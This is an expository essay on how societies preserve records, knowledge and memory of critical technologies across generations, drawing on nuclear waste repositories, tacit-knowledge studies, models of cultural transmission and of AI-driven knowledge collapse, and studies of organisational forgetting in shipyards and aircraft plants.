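# Institutions for keeping human understanding of critical technology alive across generations

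## What has to be kept: records, knowledge and memory

Some technologies remain dangerous or necessary after the people who understand them have died. A society that relies on such a technology, or lives beside its remains, has to train new people who know that it exists, can understand its records and can act when something goes wrong. Archivists, sociologists of science, historians of crafts and, above all, managers of radioactive waste have studied how to do this. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have recently taken up the same question.

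In October 2026 Finland's government licensed the world's first permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), the waste company Posiva will go on placing fuel underground until the 2120s. It will then close the site and responsibility will pass to the Finnish state. Posiva must specify and store the essential data for the state. By then, almost nobody who worked on the licence will be alive to answer questions about those data.

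### Three things that can come apart

*Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019) has the most careful vocabulary for the problem. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) published it as the final report of a seven-year project with members from 14 countries.

The agency defines a record as an object or a selected piece of information that someone has committed to a medium and kept, with enough context and structure, for later use. Knowledge is the ability, gained through learning, to understand and use records and other information. By this definition, a manual is not knowledge. To preserve knowledge, a society has to keep people learning, for instance by funding a university chair. Storing books alone preserves only the possibility of regaining that knowledge. Memory is awareness of past events, people and places, and of what people once knew. For a technology,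 that means a society's awareness that the technology exists and why it matters.

Records, knowledge and memory can be lost separately. Ancient Egyptian inscriptions survived, and people remembered that Egypt had existed, but for well over a thousand years no one could read the writing. Scholars rebuilt that knowledge in the nineteenth century with the help of the Rosetta Stone, which carries one decree in both Egyptian and Greek. At a waste site, a fire might destroy the drawings while local families still warn their children off the hill. Or the drawings might survive in an archive, in a country full of competent engineers, but nobody might know to look for them.

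The Nuclear Energy Agency distinguishes physical loss, in which the carrier of the information is gone, from epistemic loss, in which the information still exists but people cannot find or understand it. Extra copies and durable paper protect against physical loss but do much less against epistemic loss, which depends on what the reader already knows.

### Tacit knowledge

Written records leave out part of what experts know. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with introducing the idea of tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and contact with experts but cannot fully write down. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give examples from chemistry laboratories. An experienced researcher knows which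 reagents vary between suppliers and which published protocols need an adjustment that nobody mentions, and can recognise that a curve has the wrong shape without being able to fully explain how.

The best-known study of the subject is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), in which the British sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device early in 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. It ran at atmospheric pressure, where an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The laser was not large, its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. It was a good test because it was clear whether a laboratory had got its laser to work.

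In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser. He interviewed their staff, and later staff at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. A considerable literature on the laser existed by then, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded in building one from written sources alone, even with unpublished internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff, often after repeated failures. Four of the twelve transfers of information that Collins mapped involved someone working or studying elsewhere for a time.

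Secrecy explains some of this. The laboratories competed, and a member of the Canadian group told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove the feat but never enough to let others repeat it. Custodians who wanted to be understood would not hold back, so the study overstates the difficulty for them. But secrecy does not explain everything Collins found. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One recipient found this impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. In another case the laser worked only because of the inductance of a transformer, a part that people then thought insignificant. The builders could not have written down that rough electrodes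 would work or that the transformer mattered, because they did not know it themselves.

The most important finding for preservation across generations is that every laboratory that passed the skill on had itself built a working laser. Twice, people described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one. If this holds more widely, a skill of this kind can be passed down only through an unbroken chain of practitioners, and if one generation only looks after the files, its successors will have to reinvent the skill.

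How widely it holds is less certain. Collins acknowledged that a brand-new experimental device was an unusually favourable case for his argument, and that no one could rule out a laboratory succeeding from print. As he wrote, an American group was trying to do so from an exceptionally detailed article with scale drawings and part numbers, though it had begun by telephoning the authors. His later work suggests that the difficulty extends beyond lasers. Western physicists first repeated certain Russian measurements on sapphire in 1999, some 20 years after the originals, and Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them.

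Some unwritten knowledge could be written down, however. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Raccuglia and others, who trained a machine-learning model on failed attempts at chemical synthesis that had been recorded in notebooks but never published. The model was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. Better record-keeping can preserve this kind of knowledge, so the case for apprenticeship rests on what records cannot capture.

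### Repositories, passive safety and oversight

A deep geological repository is a set of tunnels and vaults far underground, built to isolate radioactive waste without human upkeep. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) describes the Finnish site, where Posiva will put spent fuel in corrosion-resistant copper canisters and lower them into holes in bedrock 1.9 billion years old. Bentonite clay will fill the tunnels, and a steel-reinforced concrete plug will seal them. The fuel will stay highly radioactive for tens of thousands of years, and Posiva estimates that its radioactivity will take about 100,000 years to fall to roughly that of the uranium ore it came from. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, safety regulations for high-level waste typically require a demonstration of safety over hundreds of thousands of years.

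No government can promise to guard a site for that long, so the design relies on passive safety, which does not depend on anyone maintaining or remembering the site. The rock, clay and metal keep groundwater away from the waste and slow any release. In all twelve countries whose rules the agency compared, the safety analysis must show that the site will meet its long-term criteria even if all records, knowledge and memory of it are lost.

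A repository still needs to be remembered, mainly because it isolates its contents only while nobody drills into it by mistake. Later generations might also have good reasons to open it on purpose, and would need to know what was inside. *Radiological Protection in Geological Disposal of Long-lived Solid Radioactive Waste* (Weiss, Larsson and colleagues, 2013) is guidance for the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most national radiation rules follow. It calls the human side of protection oversight, or "watchful care", and divides a repository's life by how much oversight there is. During direct oversight, staff and inspectors actively supervise the site. During indirect oversight, part or all of the repository has been sealed, but society still monitors the surroundings, restricts the use of the land and keeps the records. Oversight ends when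 memory of the site is lost. Someone might then break in unawares, and the authorities might not understand where the radiation was coming from.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Concept of Oversight of a Geological Disposal Facility Adopted by ICRP* (2013) sharply distinguishes oversight, which people exercise, from passive control, in which barriers work whether or not people are present. Nobody plans for oversight to end, but designers must allow for the possibility. Describing oversight as "watchful care" leaves open how much the watchers must understand. For technology in general, the term needs a stricter definition, in which people keep watch on a technical system with enough understanding of it and its purpose to notice trouble and act.

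### Why AI raises the same question

AI systems now do much of the technical work at the companies that build them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). Anthropic, another developer, says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Google's engineers still approve the code, but the capacity to check it is becoming scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision after the arrival of AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own. Few people can examine the strongest models at all.

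The comparison with nuclear waste is imperfect. Buried fuel stays in place for millennia, while AI systems change within months, and people could lose their understanding of them within a single career. AI also has no equivalent of the bedrock that helps contain buried waste without supervision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that people may be unable to supervise systems of many interacting models in real time, and that developers might have to build in guardrails before deployment, which would be a step towards passive safety. It also describes a dilemma that a repository does not pose, in which using AI may wear away the expertise people need to oversee it.

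### Three ways of losing understanding

When too few people understand a technology, a retirement, a bankruptcy or a war can wipe out that understanding, and outsiders cannot tell whether the few are right. Some have still seen merit in a small, durable body of guardians, as the nuclear engineer Alvin Weinberg did in 1972. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues instead that a society must spread the capacity to understand its systems rather than confine it to a small group of experts.

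Knowledge can also be lost because the next generation does not learn it. A field may have many excellent experts until they retire, but no successors who have done the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the concern that people who hand tasks to AI agents may never develop the basic skills of those tasks, even though they need solid knowledge of the field to step in when automation fails.

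People can also come to rely on a system they cannot check. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* uses the term "capacity dissolution" for what happens when a decision or service continues while the ability to explain, contest or repair it fades. A physician does not need to do every calculation by hand, but has to know enough to notice when a number is clinically implausible. This loss is hard to see because output holds up or even improves, and it becomes apparent only when someone has to repair the system or refuse what it recommends. It can happen even if no one retires, because experienced people over-rely on AI too, particularly just outside their own specialty, as when a seasoned programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

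The three problems make one another worse. Beginners get no practice at work that people delegate, and a small cohort of beginners becomes a small group of experts. The problems still need different remedies. Training more specialists helps when too few people hold the knowledge, but it does little if they all rely on the same tool and none can test its answers.

### The problem of evidence

No one can test an institution over the centuries it is meant to last. Engineers can use physics and chemistry to calculate how rock and copper will behave, but even there, Weiss and colleagues advise against treating estimates of radiation dose as direct measures of harm beyond several hundred years. No comparable laws exist for archives, guilds or regulators.

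Short observations are still useful because an arrangement can fail early. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that information about hazardous sites disappeared within decades where nobody had deliberately tried to preserve it. An arrangement that fails within one working life is unfit for a task that spans ten working lives. Success is much harder to establish, since fifty good years are weak evidence that an arrangement will last another five hundred.

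The remaining evidence is indirect, and all of it is flawed. Models and laboratory experiments can cover many generations of learners, but only with simplified tasks. Studies of skill loss measure real pilots and doctors, but only over months or years. Historians of lost techniques can study only the losses that somebody noticed, and crafts and institutions that lasted for centuries are hard to compare with those that failed, because the failures left few traces. Expert panels supply judgement where observation is impossible. Nuclear programmes have put measures in place, but none has yet had to work in a society that had forgotten what the measures were for. Because these flaws differ, a conclusion supported by several kinds of evidence is safer than one based on a single kind.

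## Models and laboratory tests of how knowledge passes between generations

When people learn a difficult skill, most of them end up slightly worse at it than whoever taught them. Skills survive anyway, and sometimes improve, because a few learners surpass their teachers and the next generation can learn from those few. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich turned this idea into a formula for how many learners a skill needs, which he used to explain why tools disappeared in prehistoric Tasmania. Researchers have argued about the model ever since.

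### Henrich's model

Henrich's model assigns each person a number, z, for their skill at some task, such as making nets. Each generation has N learners, who all try to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. The most common result falls short of the teacher's skill by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to pick up. β measures how widely the results scatter, and it is large when learners watching the same teacher come away with very different ideas. Henrich draws each result from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, so a lucky few do better than their teacher.

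The best of N people can be expected to stand β ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Those who copy that person land, on average, α − 0.577β below them. (The constant 0.577 appears because the long tail pulls the average above the most common result.) Combining the gain from choosing the best teacher with the loss from poor copying gives the change in average skill per generation:

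Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when Δz is zero, which happens at a critical number of learners:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

With fewer learners than this, average skill falls even though everyone studies under the best teacher alive. The table gives the formula's results for three skills of increasing difficulty.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed (N*) | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
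|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 620 | +1.87β | +0.48β |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.87β | −0.52β |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.13β | −1.52β |

If a community shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it keeps improving at the easiest of these skills but starts to lose the middle one. Henrich expected such a decline to stop short of zero, with people settling on simpler tools that they could still copy reliably.

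Difficulty matters more than the number of learners, N, because N enters the model through a logarithm. Halving N always lowers the change in average skill by 0.69β per generation, whereas raising α/β by one multiplies the number of learners needed by 2.7. Better teaching can therefore make up for a large loss of people. If it lowers α/β from 8 to 7, about 620 learners can sustain a skill that used to require 1,670. Variation among learners also helps, since it produces the few who surpass their teachers, so standardised training that reduced α and β in the same proportion would leave the critical number of learners unchanged.

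### The Tasmanian case and its critics

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanian Aboriginal people had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Some of the difference came from losses. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, and bone tools then disappeared. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer.

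Henrich assumed that all human groups have the same mental abilities and attributed the losses to isolation, which had shrunk the pool of people who could learn from one another. He put this pool, N, at 800 to 1,000, starting from an estimate of 4,000 islanders at European contact, then leaving out children and allowing for a division of labour between men and women. He rejected the idea that a cold maritime climate had made the lost tools useless. The people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived farther south in similar conditions and kept some contact with the mainland, used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing.

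Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) criticised the model and the case in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argued that children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents and do not seek out the best practitioner. If everyone copies only a parent, or copies whatever most people do, the link between population size and skill disappears. They also objected that Henrich treats skill as determined by copying, although people who have lost their best teachers could practise more.

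The critics pointed out that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up. People made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians wove baskets and built bark canoes, which are harder to make, so the record does not fit a loss of the most difficult skills. The critics then looked for studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk. They found eight, two of which supported Henrich's prediction.

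Henrich and eight co-authors replied the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. Adding learning from parents slows the change in skill, as the 2004 paper had already shown, but doesn't change the critical number of learners, provided that people sometimes copy the most skilled. They cited evidence that people do this. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn first from their parents and later from great hunters. They also argued that most of the negative studies had measured N incorrectly, because N is the number of people who share information, and a census of one group misses the neighbours it learns from.

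The reply is convincing on the mathematics, since even a little learning from the best is enough. It does not defend the Tasmanian example, which Henrich and his co-authors set aside for a separate paper. The comparative evidence remains divided. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. Mark Collard later co-wrote the critique of Henrich. The pattern is much weaker among hunter-gatherers. The evidence is divided partly because researchers disagree about what makes a technology complex. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population matters much less if complexity is defined by how strongly the parts of a technology depend on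 one another rather than by how hard it is to copy.

The assumption that learners seek out the best teacher is more plausible for modern specialists than for foragers. But Vaesen and colleagues note that specialisation also reduces the number of people learning each skill while giving them more time to practise, so a society can become more capable even as these groups of learners shrink.

Who learns from whom also matters. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* adapts a measure from population genetics and finds that one-to-many teaching can greatly reduce a population's effective size. By that measure, a thousand engineers who all trained under one person have a smaller effective population size than a thousand who trained under many different people.

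### Groups and chains in the laboratory

Experimenters have tried to reproduce these effects with volunteers. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, reports that in 2013 the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues recruited 366 male students to play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students copied and tried to improve a simple design, an arrowhead, and a harder one, a fishing net. The team concluded that larger groups lost less of what they had first learned, improved the designs more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

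Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded the opposite, that the larger groups had done worse. The dataset is small and two teams have read it in opposite ways, so it cannot settle much by itself. Other experiments tend to support Derex's view. A review of the methods, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, reports that improvements accumulate more readily in larger or partially connected groups, and when participants can teach or use language.

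A later experiment by Derex's group tested whether people need to understand a technology to improve it. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes the method, a transmission chain in which each participant represents one generation and receives the previous participant's results. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible by sliding a weight in or out along each of its four spokes.

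The team ran 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts and then passed their last two arrangements of the weights, with the times, to the next person. Everyone's pay depended partly on how well their successor did. After their attempts, participants predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The answers depended on how far the weights sat from the axle, which affects how easily the wheel spins, and on where the wheel's centre of mass lay at the start.

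The wheels' average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum possible speed was about 154. Participants' understanding did not improve, with average scores of 4.6 out of ten in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on. The wheels improved at about the same rate and understanding hardly changed. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both the spread of the weights and the centre of mass. Fifteen received a theory about the spread alone, 17 received one about the centre of mass alone, and 18 received an irrelevant one. Those who inherited half the explanation understood that half better than people with no theory but understood the other half worse, apparently because they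 tried a narrower range of wheels. A partial written explanation can therefore discourage the reader from looking further. If this happens outside the laboratory, archivists should keep test results, including failures, alongside the accepted explanation.

The experiment matters for oversight because an observer could not tell from good performance whether anyone understood the wheel. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues, in response to the wheel study, that understanding becomes necessary when conditions change. People who have learned a procedure by rote can keep succeeding while their materials and surroundings stay the same. If either changes, they need to know why the procedure worked to adapt it. The experiment did not test participants in this situation, because the wheel's track never changed. People oversee reactors and AI systems largely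 to deal with such changes.

How far the result generalises is uncertain. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* notes that another study with a similar set-up found that understanding did speed up improvement. Derex's participants also had only five attempts each and no physics teacher. The experiment showed that understanding does not arise automatically as a device improves, but not how much understanding deliberate teaching could have passed on.

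### Automation and the supply of mentors

In Henrich's model, one outstanding expert can teach an entire generation. Real experts have limited time, and that limit is central to the economist Enrique Ide's model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). Ide studies what happens to tacit knowledge when machines take over the work that beginners used to do.

People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert needs a fixed set of routine tasks done, some by machines and the rest by novices. Novices learn only by working beside an expert, and they become exactly as skilled as that expert. This resembles Collins's finding that laboratories learned to build lasers from people who had built one. Since the best experts each train more than one novice, their methods spread and the economy grows. In the long run, output grows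 by a factor of s^θ each period, where s is the number of novices per working expert and θ measures how common exceptional experts are.

Suppose machines take over more of the routine tasks. Output rises at once because machines do them better. But each top expert takes on fewer novices, and the remaining novices go to less skilled experts who previously had no staff. They learn less there and later become weaker mentors. Every novice still has a job, so the problem would not show up in employment figures.

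Ide illustrates this with an invented example in which the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2 and θ is 0.5. Under his formula, output immediately jumps by about 68%, but growth falls from about 30% to about 10% per period. By the third period after the change, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the automation. Knowledge still grows in this example, but it would stop growing if s fell to one, and below one some novices would find no mentor.

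Experts and novices would have reason to prevent this if they could agree on the right terms. A novice might be willing to pay to train with a leading expert, but novices have no savings and cannot borrow against skills that no lender could inspect or repossess. They can pay only by working for little or nothing, and automation makes that work less valuable. Experts therefore automate more than is good for later generations. Whether society loses overall depends on how heavily it weighs future income against present gains.

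Several things would reverse the result. If machines saved experts enough supervision time, each could run more projects and train more novices in total. New technology might also create tasks that need people, and automating chores that teach nothing does not harm learning. Ide adds that AI might help novices acquire tacit knowledge by giving them many worked examples and guidance on demand. Ide thinks the early evidence on young workers' employment looks more like displacement than experts taking on more projects, but it does not show where displaced novices go. The closest evidence comes from other shocks. For example, economists who graduated in weak academic job markets started at lower-ranked institutions, and their research output suffered for years.

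### Knowledge collapse

In Ide's model, novices learn whatever their mentor knows. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), people choose how hard to study, and the danger is that AI gives them less reason to study.

In this model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. A whole community shares general knowledge, such as how diseases work. Context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, applies to a single case and is useless without general knowledge. Studying a case produces both. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system and also learns something that would help others, but gets little reward for writing it up. People therefore study to solve their own cases, and general knowledge accumulates as a by-product.

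The AI in the basic model gives accurate advice about individual cases and adds nothing to general knowledge. Each person who relies on it makes a better decision today and studies less, so less flows into the common stock. The stock also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is its current level, next period's level is

X′ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + λE))

where E is everyone's total effort, λ is how much shared knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. With no effort, X shrinks every period. A smaller X also makes studying less worthwhile, because facts about a case are of little use to someone who lacks the background to interpret them. Low effort and low knowledge can then feed each other until nothing is left.

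This collapse requires a 1% fall in the reward for studying to cut studying by more than about 4%. Suppose that effort e costs e^k/k, where k is above one (Acemoglu and his co-authors call this exponent α). When X is small, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to X², while people choose effort proportional to X^(1/(2(k − 1))). If k is below 1.25, the effort they choose shrinks faster than the effort needed as X falls, so a community that starts with very little general knowledge loses the rest. A community that starts with plenty of knowledge can still keep it while AI advice is only moderately accurate. Above a threshold of accuracy, that stable high level disappears and knowledge collapses from any starting point.

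If effort responds less strongly, AI still reduces the stock of general knowledge but does not eliminate it. Better ways of pooling what people learn also help, because they make each person's effort contribute more. A more drastic remedy is limiting the accuracy of AI advice so that people have a reason to study. MIT's Stone Center summarises the policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy.

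*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls that remedy politically infeasible and objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, although the result depends on it. It acknowledges some evidence of harm, including a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. But a drop in posting is much less serious than the disappearance of general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical cohorts that never overlap, with no older people to pass on what they know. Robbins argues that including them would change the conclusions about when knowledge is stable.

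Critics also doubt the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with AI's role in designing new proteins, an example Acemoglu and his co-authors cite themselves. In an extension of their model, AI generates some general knowledge and the stock no longer falls to zero. This result is less reassuring for oversight than it may seem, because everyone in the model can use the common stock without learning it first. In practice, people have to study what an AI system has produced and stored before they can use it, and that effort could decline even while the stock stayed large.

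Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, compare one global AI system that pools what it learns from everybody with specialised systems trained on local or topic-specific data. They find that replacing the specialised systems with the global one worsens what people learn about at least one subject.

### From models to real institutions

Governments cannot yet use any of these models to work out how many experts to train. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would estimate α and β for particular tools. The figure of 620 learners holds only for a skill whose ratio of α to β is seven, and nobody knows the ratio for reactor maintenance or for checking an AI system. The models are more useful for showing that knowledge can be lost even when everyone behaves sensibly, and for identifying what to measure. An official who had read Ide, for example, would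 ask who trains beginners as well as how many beginners have jobs.

The models also show where an institution might intervene. In the model of Acemoglu and his co-authors, a licensing body that made professionals study a minimum number of cases unaided would stop the slide to zero, because effort could no longer fall to nothing. In Ide's model, a public fund that paid leading experts to take novices would ease the problem. These are inferences from the equations. Neither model includes such institutions or the possibility that they could lose their budgets, lower their standards or drift from their purpose.

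The laboratory chains leave out the same difficulty, because the experimenters recruited every successor, made sure each one received the previous person's results, and paid people to care how the next one did. An organisation that has to preserve knowledge for a century must arrange all of this itself, and keep doing so after its founders are gone.

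## Measured loss of skill in factories, cockpits, clinics and classrooms

Factories offer the best chance to measure how fast an organisation loses a skill. A shipyard or an aircraft plant builds the same thing many times and records the labour used on each one, so economists can check whether the work takes longer after a slack period. Studies of individuals are mostly shorter, but they can test what a person can still do without a machine's help.

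### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft plants

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed for an airframe fell by about 20% each time a plant doubled the total number it had built. Economists write this learning curve as

L = A × E^β

where L is the labour that one unit takes, A is the labour that the first unit took, E is the producer's experience and β is a negative number (about −0.32 for Wright's 20%). Wright measured experience by counting every unit built so far. On that measure, a plane built twenty years ago by people who have since retired counts for as much as last week's.

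Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, allowed experience to fade. In their version, the stock of experience changes from one month to the next according to

E′ = δE + q

where E is last month's stock, E′ is this month's, q is the number of units built in between, and δ is the fraction of the old stock that survives. If δ is one, nothing fades and the equation reduces to Wright's count. If δ is below one, a plant that builds q units every month approaches a ceiling of q/(1 − δ), because it eventually forgets as much each month as it learns. The ceiling is 25 months' output when δ is 0.96 and only four months' output when δ is 0.75. A plant that stops building altogether still has a fraction δ^12 of its experience after a year.

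Argote and her co-authors estimated δ for the Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* (Bongers, 2017) reports that 16 yards built 2,580 ships to the same design, and that the labour per ship fell by more than half between December 1941 and December 1944. Forgetting is hard to see while productivity is rising this fast, so researchers detect it by comparing old experience with new, as the Financial Times' *How economies forget* explains. If a yard's recent output predicts its productivity much better than its output from a year earlier does, the older experience has lost most of its value.

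Argote and colleagues concluded from data on 13 shipyards that knowledge gained through production faded rapidly. Bongers reports their estimate that only 3.2% of a yard's experience at the start of a year would remain at the end, which is equivalent to keeping 75% each month.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives to control for the mix of ships each yard was building. The new estimates of forgetting were much smaller and, in Thompson's words, "may well be zero". The Financial Times gives Thompson's range as 3 to 6% a month. Thompson's earlier work had already weakened the standard account of the Liberty ships. Bongers notes that it traced the rise in output per worker at the Calship yard largely to extra equipment and a fall in the quality of the ships. Ignoring these factors overstates how much the workforce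 learned, which also makes estimates of how fast it forgot unreliable.

Other wartime records are evidence against very fast forgetting. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes an armoured car that Ford began to build in May 1943. Monthly output peaked at 400 that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. If Ford's plant had been losing a quarter of its experience each month, labour per car should have risen soon afterwards, but it kept falling. The example is not decisive, because Ford never stopped production and because a general trend of falling costs could have hidden some forgetting. Across all its data, the paper attributes about half of the fall in costs to that trend and only about half to experience.

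### The Lockheed TriStar

Peacetime airliner production is more useful for measuring forgetting because orders rise and fall with the market. For *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard obtained Lockheed's labour records for the L-1011 TriStar. Lockheed built 250 TriStars between 1970 and 1984, with yearly output ranging from 4 to 42.

The first planes followed Wright's curve closely. The 112th took about 226,000 hours of direct labour, roughly a sixth of what the first had taken. Labour per plane then rose to a second peak at the 181st, which Lockheed finished in March 1980, when output was already rising again. This timing rules out the simple explanation that Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll, because in that case labour per plane would have peaked when output was lowest.

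Benkard added one parameter to the ordinary curve to let experience fade, and this explained more than three quarters of the variation that the curve had left unexplained. In the preferred version, Lockheed kept 96% of its experience each month, or 61% over a year. Benkard estimated β at −0.63, so a year without production would have raised the labour needed for the next plane by about 36%.

The table shows how much experience each estimate implies a producer would keep if it stopped work completely.

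| Estimate | Kept each month | Left after one year | Left after five years | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues | 75% | 3% | almost nothing | 2 months |
| Liberty ships, Thompson, as given by the Financial Times | 94% to 97% | 48% to 69% | 2% to 16% | 11 to 23 months |
| Lockheed TriStar, Benkard | 96% | 61% | 9% | 17 months |

The estimates for one year differ greatly, but they all imply that little knowledge remains after five years, unless the true rate of forgetting is zero, as Thompson allows. Nobody observed a five-year halt, and the last columns are extrapolations that hold the monthly rate constant. Organisations might instead lose their newest recruits' knowledge quickly and keep a core for decades.

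Losing experience in this sense also means only that a producer becomes slower at a job. A yard on Wright's curve that had lost 97% of its experience would need about three times as much labour for its next ship, but could still build it. The equation cannot represent a producer that no longer knows how to do the job, and it measures routine efficiency rather than the ability to diagnose an unusual fault.

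### How an organisation forgets

A firm can lose skill without any of its workers forgetting anything. When business was slow, Lockheed laid people off, and Benkard notes that aircraft firms often cannot get the same workers back. The union contract made the disruption worse because workers with seniority could claim vacancies in higher grades and, during layoffs, displace junior colleagues, who displaced others in turn. A single opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn.

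Skill also transferred only partly between products. In 1978 Lockheed began building a TriStar variant with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, in the same plants as the older model. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the experience from one version carried over to the other, and that the first plane of the new type took about 25% more labour than another of the older model would have. Keeping a team busy with similar work may therefore preserve less of its original skill than managers expect.

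Benkard also used the model to compare production schedules. Building a single version at 40 planes a year would have taken 13% less labour per plane, on average, than building the same number at 20 a year, because the plant would have lost less experience between planes. But a plant that has to be ready at any time does better with slow, continuous work than with a burst of production, even though each plane costs more. With 96% retention, a plant making 40 planes a year can accumulate at most about 83 planes' worth of experience, and one making 20 a year about 42. If the faster plant then closes while the slower one keeps working, its experience falls below the slower plant's within a year and a half and continues to decline.

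Some economists doubt that Lockheed forgot much. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, the last two of whom had analysed costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. They examined costs around strikes, when production workers are away but supervisors and managers stay and do some of their work. Costs on both the TriStar and McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 rose slightly, then quickly returned to normal. They also built a model of production that included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft, for which airlines sometimes demanded parts from unfinished planes. The model closely matched the MD-80's costs without including organisational forgetting.

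The strike evidence is much stronger against rapid forgetting than against Benkard's estimate. A three-month halt would raise labour per plane by only about 8% at his 96% retention rate, which might well look like a slight increase, but by more than 70% at a rate of 75%, which would have been obvious. Strikers also return to their old jobs, whereas many laid-off workers do not, so strikes are weak evidence about the losses caused by turnover. The argument about parts is harder to answer. Lockheed's data on shortages were unavailable, so Kleiner and his co-authors used a proxy, and adding it made forgetting appear less important. Benkard had tested whether the 1977 strike explained the rise in labour and found that it did not, but he had no measure of missing parts.

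Poor data can make the method useless. Bongers applied it to three modern fighter jets, using the yearly prices the US government paid. For the F-22, the estimated yearly retention was about 250%, with a standard error of more than 500%. Retention of 250% would mean that experience more than doubled each year by itself. An estimate this imprecise is as compatible with no forgetting as with total forgetting, though Bongers interprets it as a sign that all the experience faded within a year.

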